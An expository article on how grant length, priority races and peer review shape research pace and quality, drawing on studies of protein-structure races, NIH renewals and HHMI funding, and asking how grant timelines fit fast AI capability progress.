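# Slow research funding and the speed of AI progress

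## How research is funded, published and paced

The pace of research depends on how long funders commit their money, how soon researchers publish, and how much time both spend on applications and review. Some scientists and philosophers hold that this pace affects the quality of results and the safety of dangerous technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case for that view because the abilities of AI systems now change greatly within the three to five years that a public research grant typically lasts.

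### The project grant

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define a grant as an upfront payment for research whose output nobody can fully specify in advance. The funder does not dictate what the researcher must deliver and cannot ask for the money back if the work fails. Prizes, by contrast, are paid only for success, and research contracts specify the product. Grants therefore suit exploratory work. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) once gave a young professor, Ronald Rivest, a grant with the general title "concrete computational complexity". Rivest and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, the encryption method that opened the way to secure commerce on the internet.

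The R01 is the most common independent project grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A named investigator proposes a project with a defined scope. A panel of scientists, which NIH calls a study section, judges its merit, and an advisory council then reviews it. According to NIH's *Research Project (R01)*, the grant normally lasts one to five years, and an investigator who wants to continue after that must compete again. Most project grants last four years because Congress required NIH to keep the average to that length, according to *Explaining the 4-Year Duration of Most Research Project Grants* (2012) from NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes.

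NIH funded 21.6% of applications for R01s and equivalent grants in 2023 but only 13.0% in 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). Total spending on these grants rose over the same period. In 2025, applications grew by 12% while NIH made fewer new awards, probably in part because it paid for more of them several years in advance. Under a fixed budget, longer commitments leave less money for new grants.

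Before research grants became common, scientists such as Galileo needed wealthy patrons, who tended to pull research toward subjects they found tasteful or prestigious. Azoulay and Li trace the earliest recorded grant system to the Paris Académie des Sciences in the 1830s. Britain's Royal Society later made 2,316 government grants to 938 scientists between 1849 and the First World War. In the United States, private foundations were the main patrons of science before 1940, and they mostly supported whole institutions. The Depression forced the Rockefeller Foundation to suspend its support for institutions and make project grants instead, typically for three years. Alan Gregg, one of its officers, objected in a 1937 memorandum that "the hesitant uncertainty of short-term grants all but insults the intelligence" of recipients and makes a mockery of long-term planning.

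That grant originated when officials of the US Public Health Service had expiring wartime contracts for medical research transferred to NIH and turned them into grants. By the middle of 1946 they had set up sixteen study sections. The NSF, founded in 1950, also chose to fund projects that university researchers proposed themselves, and the European Research Council adopted many of the same practices in 2007. Peer review, the judging of proposals and papers by other experts, took longer to become obligatory. The historian Melinda Baldwin shows in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"* (2018) that journals and funders treated outside referees as optional well into the twentieth century.

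### From results to careers

A result does little for a scientist's career until it is published, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes it first. When several teams pursue the same finding, they race for priority, and Azoulay and Li note that they often keep their work secret in the meantime. In *I'm going to halve my publication output*, published by Dementia Researcher, a professor complains that science values speed above rigour because researchers get more credit for being first than for being careful. Economists have tested this claim.

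Researchers win grants and jobs with their publications. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2020) explains in *Research funders need to embrace slow science* that applicants have to show funders they will use the money well, that a record of papers is objective evidence that they can, and that they usually have little time to build one. Young researchers have the least time. University Affairs' *The Slow Science Movement* reports that Ruth Müller, who studied postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences, found many of them taking one temporary post after another and working to outpace their peers.

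Bishop thinks that young researchers overestimate how much the system rewards the number of papers they publish, at least in Britain, where most major funders ask for a list of best papers and the national research assessment caps how many each institution may submit. One of Bishop's readers replied that doctoral students still need a few hasty papers before their three years are up. Benoit-Antoine Bacon, a neuropsychologist and university dean, told University Affairs that more and more established scientists run a safe, productive programme to guarantee renewal of their funding and a slower one for their best work.

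### Long terms, late release and paperwork

"Slow research" can mean very different things. With patient funding, a funder commits money for much longer than the usual three to five years and tolerates early failure. This lets scientists work on problems that may yield nothing for a long time. It does not require them to work slowly, and it may well lead to a difficult discovery sooner.

One reason to tolerate failure is that a large group of unlikely projects can have a good chance of producing at least one success. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 projects, each costing $1 million and each with an independent chance of curing cancer. If that chance is one in 100,000, the probability that at least one project succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000, or about 86%. (They print the chance as 0.00001 percent, which would give only 2%, but their answer of 87% requires a chance of about one in 100,000.)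 The portfolio is worth funding even though almost every project fails, provided that the funder does not judge each investigator by whether the project succeeded.

A team can delay publication without slowing its research, either to check the result again or because publishing it might help someone do harm. The knowledge exists in the meantime, but fewer people have it. Teams competing to be first also keep results to themselves, for reasons unrelated to caution, so late publication alone is not a sign of care.

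Application procedures also delay research. NIAID's *Understand Standard Due Dates & Review Cycles*, a guide from NIH's institute for infectious diseases, puts the usual time from application deadline to award at 8 to 20 months for applicants who succeed on their first attempt. Most do not, and apply again. NSF tries to tell applicants its decision within six months. Review may catch bad designs, as intended, but waiting for a decision does not give researchers more time to work on the problem.

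The physicist Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, wrote a satire about how funding can slow science, *The Mark Gable Foundation* (1948). Mark Gable, the richest man in the United States, thinks science moves too fast and wants to slow it down. The narrator advises him to endow a foundation with thirty million dollars a year to fund research. Gable should take the most active researchers out of their laboratories and appoint them to ten committees of twelve, which would judge applications. He should also offer about twenty large prizes for the best papers of the year. The best scientists would then spend their days on other people's proposals, while the rest would choose problems that looked promising and were fairly sure to produce something publishable. Output might rise greatly for a few years, but "by going after the obvious, pretty soon science would dry out". For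 a charter, the narrator recommends any of the recent bills in Congress to create a National Science Foundation.

The scheme works because it slows science while hurrying scientists. Gable's applicants have less time to think than before, and they spend it on safer questions. The foundation delays all original research, whether or not it is harmful. A satire is not evidence, but Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, have since found that NIH renews riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and that the penalty is larger for new investigators.

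In an unpublished appendix to his book *The Voice of the Dolphins*, Szilard also sketched the opposite arrangement, a nearly pure form of patient funding. A foundation selects gifted scientists as early in life as possible and pays each of them $40,000 a year for life. A fellow may put up to half of this into research, and the foundation adds five dollars for every one, so $20,000 becomes a budget of $120,000. At first, two-thirds of the fellows do no research at all. The foundation accepts this because it expects their work would have been mediocre anyway, and the fellows who do work are free to attack problems with "no promise of immediate results".

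### The slow science movement

Slow science is the view that research should have time to mature and that short-term output targets should not drive it. The name comes from the Slow Food movement, which began in Italy in the 1980s. In 2010 the anthropologist Joël Candau sent colleagues an appeal against judging scientists by the length of their CVs, and more than 4,000 scientists later signed it. A group of German academics, the Slow Science Academy, published a manifesto that FORRT's *Slow science* dates to the same year. In the long passages John Horgan quotes in *The "Slow Science" Movement Must Be Crushed!*, the signatories accept the fast science of their day, with its constant flow of journal papers, blogs and publicity. They ask that a slower kind survive beside it, with time to read, to fail and to misunderstand one another.

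The Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers wrote *Another science is possible!* (2011) in response to the University of Leuven's dismissal of Barbara Van Dyck, a researcher who had publicly defended an action against a field of genetically modified potatoes. Stengers traces fast science to the chemist Justus von Liebig, whose laboratory at Giessen trained students to a doctorate in four years from the 1820s on. An earlier chemist had thought the craft took a lifetime to learn. Liebig's students worked with purified substances and standard protocols and learned nothing of the traditional trades.

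Stengers grants that such science is reliable, because competent colleagues try hard to refute each claim. But they test it under controlled conditions. Once a product leaves the laboratory, its safety depends on circumstances those colleagues never examined, and someone has to establish its reliability again. She argues that aeroplanes are safe enough because people agree to prevent crashes whatever it takes, and that until recently there was no comparable agreement about sustainability. She therefore asks researchers to bring in people with other kinds of knowledge who have the power to object, and to accept that the process will be slow and full of friction. She also makes the modest practical suggestions that participation in meetings should be more than a formality, and that experts should disclose what they have learned, and from whom, before they speak outside their field. This argument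 bears more directly on safety than any of the movement's others. It favours slowness because wider scrutiny takes time, so a delay without that scrutiny would achieve nothing.

Uta Frith, a psychologist known for work on autism, suggested limiting each scientist to one paper a year and perhaps capping the number of grants anyone may hold at once, as Times Higher Education reported in *Restrict researchers to one paper a year, says UCL professor* (2019). Frith, who had some 351 publications and regretted several of them, called the limit "utopian". Bishop, who supports the general idea, counted 1,135 journal articles with "autism" or "autistic" in the title in 2010 and 3,075 in 2019, or around eight a day, which is more than anyone could read.

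The movement's complaints are plausible, but its evidence is weak. In *The Dangers of Fast Science*, the historian Naomi Oreskes (2024) writes that researchers publish more than seven million academic papers a year, up from fewer than a million in 1980. She concedes that science has no definition of "rushing" and that her evidence is circumstantial. She also recalls that geologists took about half a century to accept continental drift. That example can also be used to argue against slowness, since Alfred Wegener was right and his colleagues were slow to see it.

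Others object to slowing science down. The pharmacologist Jennifer Schnellmann (2017), reviewing Stengers's later book *Another Science is Possible*, argued that science already moves too slowly. American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* defends large output because more papers mean more chances to make breakthroughs and correct errors, so cutting the number could make science less reliable. A Times Higher Education reader warned that if only some countries adopted Frith's limit, ambitious researchers would move to the others.

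### The grant calendar and the pace of AI

These arguments grew up around sciences in which a four-year project usually ends in a world much like the one in which it began. Capability progress in AI, meaning improvement in what the systems can do as distinct from how safe or well understood they are, runs to another calendar. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

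AI performance on paid work has also risen steeply, though from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its own model scored 41.3%.

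Suppose a scientist had applied to NIH by the 5 June 2025 deadline for a four-year study of what AI systems cannot yet do in mathematics. NIH funds biomedicine, so this example only illustrates the timing. On NIH's usual timetable, the grant would have started between February 2026 and February 2027. Epoch retired the hardest problems as a useful test in September 2026. By then the study would have been funded for seven months at most, and its grant might still have been five months away. The funding would run until 2030 or 2031.

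A study of one model's weaknesses would be outdated by the end of that timetable. A study of a more general question, such as how to tell whether any trained system pursues the goals its developers intended, might still be useful, and it might need all four years or many more. Whether patient funding can matter for AI depends on how much of the important work is this general and whether its results arrive before people need them. A larger doubt is whether slower research makes a dangerous technology safer at all, or only postpones the same dangers along with the benefits.

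## Why racing to publish first lowers quality

Slowing research down can make it safer only if rushing lowers its quality. Scientists have long believed that it does. Charles Darwin complained that naming each species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". The belief is hard to test, because outsiders can rarely tell how long a project took, how well the team did it, or who else was attempting it. The economists Hill and Stein, who quote Darwin in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), found evidence on all three in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required structural biologists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it.

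### When to stop work

Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists working on the same idea. Each decides how much to spend to start the project, for example on growing the protein crystal that X-ray measurements require. Spending more raises the probability, g, that they succeed. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work, m, before publishing. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but more and more slowly. Neither scientist knows whether or when the other has started, and whoever publishes first receives the larger share of the credit.

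A scientist with no rival would keep working until the proportional rate of improvement, Q′(m)/Q(m), fell to r, the rate at which she discounts future rewards. In their proof appendix, Hill and Stein show that a possible rival adds a term to r, so she stops while the work is still improving quickly. That term is larger when a rival is more likely to exist, when the two start closer together, and when the gap between the winner's credit and the loser's is wider.

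A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that a paper's quality after a scientist has worked on it for time m is 1 − e^(−m), that only the first to publish gets any credit, and that a rival publishes first at a constant rate h. The scientist's chance of still being ahead at time m is e^(−hm). Ignoring discounting, she therefore maximises quality multiplied by that chance, e^(−hm)(1 − e^(−m)). Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−m)/(1 − e^(−m)) = h, so she should stop at m = ln((1 + h)/h), when quality is 1/(1 + h). With h = 0.1, she works for 2.4 units of time and reaches a quality of 0.91. With h = 1, she stops after 0.69 units, at a quality of 0.50. Stopping early is sensible because if she worked for 2.4 units against the faster rival, she would have a one in eleven chance of still being first.

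A question's importance affects when scientists stop work only by attracting competition, since it does not appear in the stopping rule itself. Both scientists invest more in trying to start a promising project, so each is more likely to have a rival, and both hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the questions they consider most important.

### Evidence from protein structures

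To work out a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more rounds of adjustment give a better model but take more time. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. Their quality index combines three scores that the Protein Data Bank calculates or checks itself: the resolution of the X-ray data, the fit of the model to data held back for testing, and the share of implausible bond angles. They measured working time from the X-ray session to the deposit of the structure in the data bank. This excludes the time spent growing the crystal, which is often long.

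They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. The prediction used only facts available beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They counted a project as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a matching structure when the first team's became public.

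Among ordinary university and company labs, around 6% of projects at the 10th percentile of potential ended in a race, and projects at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of those projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in time became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

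Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the quality estimate by only about a tenth. A stronger check comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other labs, so they have much less reason to race. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of lab, more than four months of working time and 0.4 standard deviations of quality, to competition. The 0.4 figure is safer to rely on than the 0.7, part of which may reflect harder proteins.

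The same comparison suggests that taking longer improves a structure only if the team spends the extra time working on it. Structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other labs on average, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their work was at least as good.

Structures from projects that ended in a race were hardly any worse than others, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein reply that races visible afterwards are a poor guide to how much competition a scientist feared at the time. Scientists know in advance that human proteins attract more rivals than those of other species, so Hill and Stein used that difference instead. They estimate that the extra competition for human proteins shortened work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The method assumes that structures of human proteins differ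 in quality from others only because of competition, which nobody can fully verify.

In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined having a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Perhaps much of the time they gave up was slack, or perhaps people dislike admitting that they would skip checks. The results were similar among 8,237 researchers in fields from ecology to social psychology, although fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

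In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, Clancy read an early version of this work as evidence of real but moderate harm. Racing cut working time only from about 1.9 years to 1.7. Clancy also describes research by Michaël Bikard on 39 discoveries that academic and industrial scientists each made independently. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the industrial one. That finding measures trust, which may not track quality.

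Even a moderate loss of quality can matter if it leaves a result not good enough for some use. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit it takes a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) or finer. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs are coarser than that.

### What losing a race costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to scientists when a competitor "scoops" them by publishing first. They identified 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017 in which the losing team had already deposited its protein structure when the winner's became public. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected X-ray data in February 2012 on an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its data seven months later but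 deposited a structure one week before Leiden did. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team noted that both teams had found essentially the same arrangement, but over five years Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

That outcome is fairly typical. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations on average than the papers that beat them, or 44% of the pair's total. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scooped scientists' future work drew 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if they were novices. Reputation could outweigh priority, since a little-known lab that beat a prominent one received only 46% of the pair's citations.

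Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they expected to happen if they had just finished a very promising project. The table compares the biologists' average answers with the outcomes of actual races, both for all races and for those most like the one in the question.

| | Scientists' expectation | All races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
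| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Shortfall in citations against the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Some respondents may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein. That would explain part of the gap in the first row, but not why they expected so much less credit for coming second.

In the model, this pessimism lowers quality. If a rival is certain to be in the race, the pressure that competition adds to Hill and Stein's stopping rule equals the gap between the winner's and loser's shares of credit, divided by the greatest possible difference between their starting dates. The actual gap in citations is 0.12 (0.56 minus 0.44), but scientists expect a gap of 0.42, which makes the pressure about three and a half times as strong as the citation record warrants. With the quality curve from the earlier example, starting dates up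 to one unit of time apart and no discounting, teams that knew the true split would reach a quality of 0.89. They would stop at 0.70 under the split they expect, and at 0.50 if the winner took everything. Better information might therefore relieve some of the pressure without any new rule, though citations are only one part of what a scientist can lose.

### How careless methods spread

In the stopping model, scientists weigh risks and choose to hurry. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that methods can deteriorate even if every scientist is honest and nobody responds to incentives. The paper simulates 100 labs. A lab that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step, an old lab closes, and the most successful of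 ten randomly chosen labs founds a new one, which copies the founder's methods with small random changes.

In their model, selection strongly favors careless labs. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and every lab detects 80% of the true ones. A careful lab starts a study in 62.5% of periods and wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses. A careless lab starts one in 76.5% of periods and wrongly confirms 20%. If both test only new hypotheses, the careful lab publishes about 8 papers over 100 periods, 36% of them wrong, and the careless lab publishes about 20, 69% of them wrong.

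Speed accounts for little of the careless lab's lead. The lab runs only 22% more studies, but each is twice as likely to produce a publishable result, because journals in the model can't distinguish false positives from real discoveries. If every lab worked at the same pace, the careless lab would keep most of its advantage.

In the simulation, effort fell steadily and the share of false results rose. Smaldino and McElreath then had labs repeat each other's experiments, and a lab lost 100 times the value of a new result when its finding failed to replicate. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, even in runs where half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and the luckiest of them outperformed every careful lab, so new labs copied their methods.

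To find evidence outside their simulation, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. The reviews covered social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved despite repeated calls for larger studies. These data fit the idea that selection outweighs good advice, but they show power staying low rather than the deterioration that the simulation predicts. Smaldino and McElreath call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and they acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge the quality of research as well as its quantity.

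The outcome also depends on where hypotheses come from. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that can spend effort on theory in order to test ideas more likely to be true. In this model, careful laboratory work returned, and false positives fell to a technical minimum even without replication. The reason may be that carelessness gives a lab less of an advantage when more hypotheses are true. With the earlier numbers, the careless lab publishes 2.5 times as many papers as the careful one if one in ten new hypotheses is true, but only 1.4 times as many if half are. This supports the slow science movement's request for time to read and think before starting an experiment more than it supports a general reduction in pace.

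Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) added the race for priority to an evolutionary model of this kind in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. Their simulated scientists compete to be first with a statistically significant result. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, which raises the risk of being scooped, as they explain in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*. The population of scientists evolves towards small samples.

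Tiokhin and colleagues found two changes that reduce the effect. The first is giving more credit for second-place results, as the journal eLife and the publisher PLOS do by considering papers that a competitor has recently scooped. Tiokhin called this reform "no panacea" in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*. The second is raising the cost of setting up each study, which makes running many small, quick studies less attractive. If that holds outside the model, reforms that make studies cheaper and easier to start could also make them smaller.

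### What speed buys and what repair costs

Racing also has benefits. Competition encourages effort, and crediting whoever publishes first gives scientists a reason to disclose their findings. Having several teams helps most at the start of a project, when success is partly luck. Speed can also save lives. Hill and Stein note that the rapid release of the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein was a key input to COVID-19 vaccines.

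Hill and Stein give this benefit too little weight in their theory. They compare racing scientists with an imaginary planner who cares only about the knowledge, not who produces it. They assume that delay is no worse for the planner than for the scientist, so in their model a race can only make publication too early. During an epidemic, delay may harm the public far more than it harms any researcher, in which case some of the hurry is useful.

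Later researchers also recovered much of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimated how good each first structure would have been if its team had behaved like a structural genomics group. Improved versions eventually closed about 75% of the gap between that estimate and the first structure's actual quality. On average, the first improvement took 3.1 years and the best version took 4.1.

These repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and new measurements. Hill and Stein estimate that solving a structure again costs about $120,000. Depending on which repeats count as repairs, teams did this 19,000 to 55,000 times since 1971, at a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The top of the range counts every repeat, including some that teams might have made without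 a race, but the middle is still comparable to the $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project.

Rushing wastes much less when later researchers can build on the first attempt. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had feared a competitor and published a year earlier with half the species, other researchers could have added the rest without repeating his work.

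### When repair comes too late

A poor protein structure does little harm before someone produces a better one, because its quality scores are public and a drug designer can see that it falls short. Other results go into use before anyone can improve them. In a clinical trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Hill and Stein point out that correcting the study would have meant enrolling new volunteers and starting almost from scratch. Regulators and patients could not easily wait for that in a pandemic.

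The simplified race can include this kind of harm. Suppose that people act on a result as soon as it appears, and that its flaws do damage in proportion to the missing quality, 1 − Q. The net benefit is then Q − D(1 − Q), where D is the damage from a completely bad result divided by the benefit of a perfect one. If the damage falls on other people, the racing team still stops at a quality of 1/(1 + h), regardless of D. Publication therefore does more harm than good if D is greater than 1/h. That threshold is 10 when h = 0.1, but only 1 when h = 1.

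Fierce competition is therefore most dangerous where errors are severe and hard to reverse, and competing does not in itself make people more careful there. The same reasoning applies to a company that rushes to release an AI system whose flaws can do damage before anyone corrects them. Structural biologists took three or four years to repair their work, but a repair that slow would come too late to prevent the damage from such a system.

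Scoop protection can give a team the confidence to keep working, but it cannot undo the effects of a flawed result that a rival has already released. Hill and Stein discuss a more direct remedy, ending the race once one team has made a successful start. In their model, rivals only add pressure to stop early after that point, so the leading team could finish carefully without much loss to anyone else. Early structural biologists had an informal rule like this. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to solve the structure. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep quiet about their projects.

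## What longer grants change in the research done

A scientist whose grant is about to end needs results by the renewal date, even if nobody else is working on the problem. A longer grant postpones that deadline, and advocates expect scientists to use the extra time for riskier and more original work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, gave this reason when it lengthened its awards from five years to seven. In theory, longer grants have this effect only if the funder also tolerates early failure, and there is little evidence that length matters by itself.

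### Why exploring takes time and tolerance

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that will probably turn out worse. Trying the new method usually means a loss at first, but the worker learns from the result and can keep the new method if it succeeds or return to the old one if it fails. The longer the worker can use what they learned, the larger the early loss worth accepting.

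Suppose a known method yields 1 unit of results a year. A new method has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it yields 2 units a year from the start. If it fails, it yields nothing, and the scientist can switch back after the first year. Over two years, trying the new method first yields 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units on average, slightly less than the known method's 2. Over three years, it yields 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 units on average, more than the known method's 3.

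| Years | Known method | Exploring, with a switch back after failure | Exploring, if failure ends the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.3 | 6.0 |

With these payoffs, exploring over T years is worthwhile if the new method's chance of working is above 1/(T + 1). That threshold is one half for a one-year grant, one in five for a four-year grant, and one in ten for a nine-year grant. But if the funder cancels the grant after a failed first year, the chance must be above one half however long the grant is, just as for a one-year grant. With a 0.3 chance of success, exploring over ten years is still worthwhile if the funder keeps at least about 64% of the scientists whose first year fails.

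T is the number of years the discovery stays useful, and the length of the grant is only one limit on it. If a technique works on only one generation of AI models, and those models go out of use after two years, a ten-year grant gives no more reason to develop it than a two-year grant does.

Manso points out that a team should explore more than a lone worker, because every member benefits from one member's discovery. Suppose two scientists each have two years, and one explores a new method that both will adopt if it works. Together they have a 30% chance of producing 7 units and a 70% chance of producing 3, for an average of 4.2, against 4 if neither explores. But the explorer's own output averages 1.9, against 2 if she doesn't explore, so she has no reason to volunteer unless someone credits her for her colleague's gain.

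Manso then adds a third option for the worker, doing nothing, and an employer who has to design the pay. To encourage exploration, the employer should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for late success. Someone who starts badly and ends well should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The worker also needs prompt feedback and a long-term commitment that the employer cannot easily break.

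In the model, the threat of dismissal pushes people towards conventional methods but also stops them from shirking. Either effect can be larger, so keeping everyone permanently is not always best. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, describe the same difficulty for scientists. Outsiders often can't tell whether a project failed because the scientist took a worthwhile risk or because she did not work very hard, so rewards that encourage hard work tend to discourage risk.

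A laboratory experiment supports the main prediction. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had volunteers run a simulated lemonade stand for twenty rounds. They could copy a previous manager's strategy or look for a better one. Those whose pay depended only on profits in the last ten rounds explored more and did better than those who received a fixed wage or a share of profits throughout. Threatening to end the game early after poor results weakened the incentive to explore. The task was very different from scientific research, but the experiment isolates the effect of how people are paid, which studies of real grants rarely do.

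### Howard Hughes investigators and their peers

HHMI's awards resemble the arrangement Manso recommends. The institute funds people instead of defined projects, lets them change direction, and judges them over several years. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with scientists who depended on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and are harder to renew after a failure.

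HHMI selects some of the best biologists in the country, so simply comparing its investigators with other scientists would mix the effect of the award with the effect of talent they already had. Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of HHMI investigators and measured how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

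After their appointment, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the prizewinners and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper. Their research also changed direction more often.

HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind, including hits and flops. Taking more risks could produce more of both, but flops seem to have made up about the same share of their work as before, so the increase in flops may only reflect higher output. The rise in hits is more striking, though larger budgets could account for some of it.

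The comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from length, because HHMI awards are also larger and give scientists more freedom, as Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. HHMI's selectors may also have recognised promise that did not yet show in publications, and weighting by past record cannot correct for that. The HHMI comparison is good evidence that money, time and freedom together help elite scientists produce more important work, but much weaker evidence for adding two years to an ordinary grant.

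### Which projects NIH renews

If tolerating failure matters as much as Manso's model implies, the renewal decision is as important as the length of the grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 cycles of NIH project grants from 1980 to 2015, where a cycle runs from one competitive review to the next. NIH renewed 45.2% of cycles overall, with rates of 40.4% for first cycles and 51.5% for later ones.

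Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred how risky a project was from the papers each cycle produced, because nobody can observe that risk directly. They used four measures and, on each, compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Measure | What makes a grant risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
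| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but ignore the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | It combines topics in ways new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | It combines topics that no other grant holder in the same review group had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps are large, given that fewer than half of all grants are renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the investigator's age, past citations and funding, the institution and the review panel, among other things, but they call the gaps associations and do not claim that risk caused the refusals. The true penalty could be larger, because they had no data on initial proposals that NIH rejected and left out grants that produced no papers.

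NIH does not object to novelty itself. It renewed grants on recently introduced combinations of topics more often, by about as much as it renewed risky grants less often. Reviewers can reward novelty while avoiding risk because a new idea is not always risky to pursue. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was startling but fairly simple to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours recruit blood vessels was riskier because it was uncertain and technically hard to build on, and for more than a decade few scientists tried.

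A public funder should turn down some risky projects, so a penalty for risk is not necessarily a mistake. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this one is too high. On two of the four measures, it was larger in novel fields, where reviewers have the least basis for confidence that a project will fail. And among the grants NIH renewed, later patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. This could be because reviewers held risky proposals to a higher standard or because a few big successes raised the average, so it doesn't prove that the proposals NIH narrowly refused were worth funding. On the measure of extreme outcomes, the pattern reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the papers the first cycle had produced.

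A longer term would postpone this penalty without removing it. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that it shrank at later renewals. Investigators who had announced their change of direction to reviewers faced about the same penalty as those who had not. NIH has special awards for high-risk research, but it made only 106 in 2021, equal to 1.4% of that year's ordinary project grants.

Needing fewer renewals would still help a slow project survive. On four-year grants, a scientist with a twelve-year project must win renewal twice, and at the average rates has about a 21% chance of doing so. On six-year grants, the scientist must win renewal only once, and the chance is about 40%. The calculation assumes that longer grants would not change the renewal rates. It also assumes that the scientist has no other source of money, so it overstates the difference for well-connected laboratories.

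### What professors say they would do

To separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size, Myers and Tham surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 leading American research institutions, in fields from engineering to history. Each imagined receiving a grant of random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and random length, between two and ten years. They then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The most common choices were to enlarge current projects (61%) and take on riskier ones (53%), followed by working faster (36%), moving in new directions (33%) and making their work more accurate or reliable (17%).

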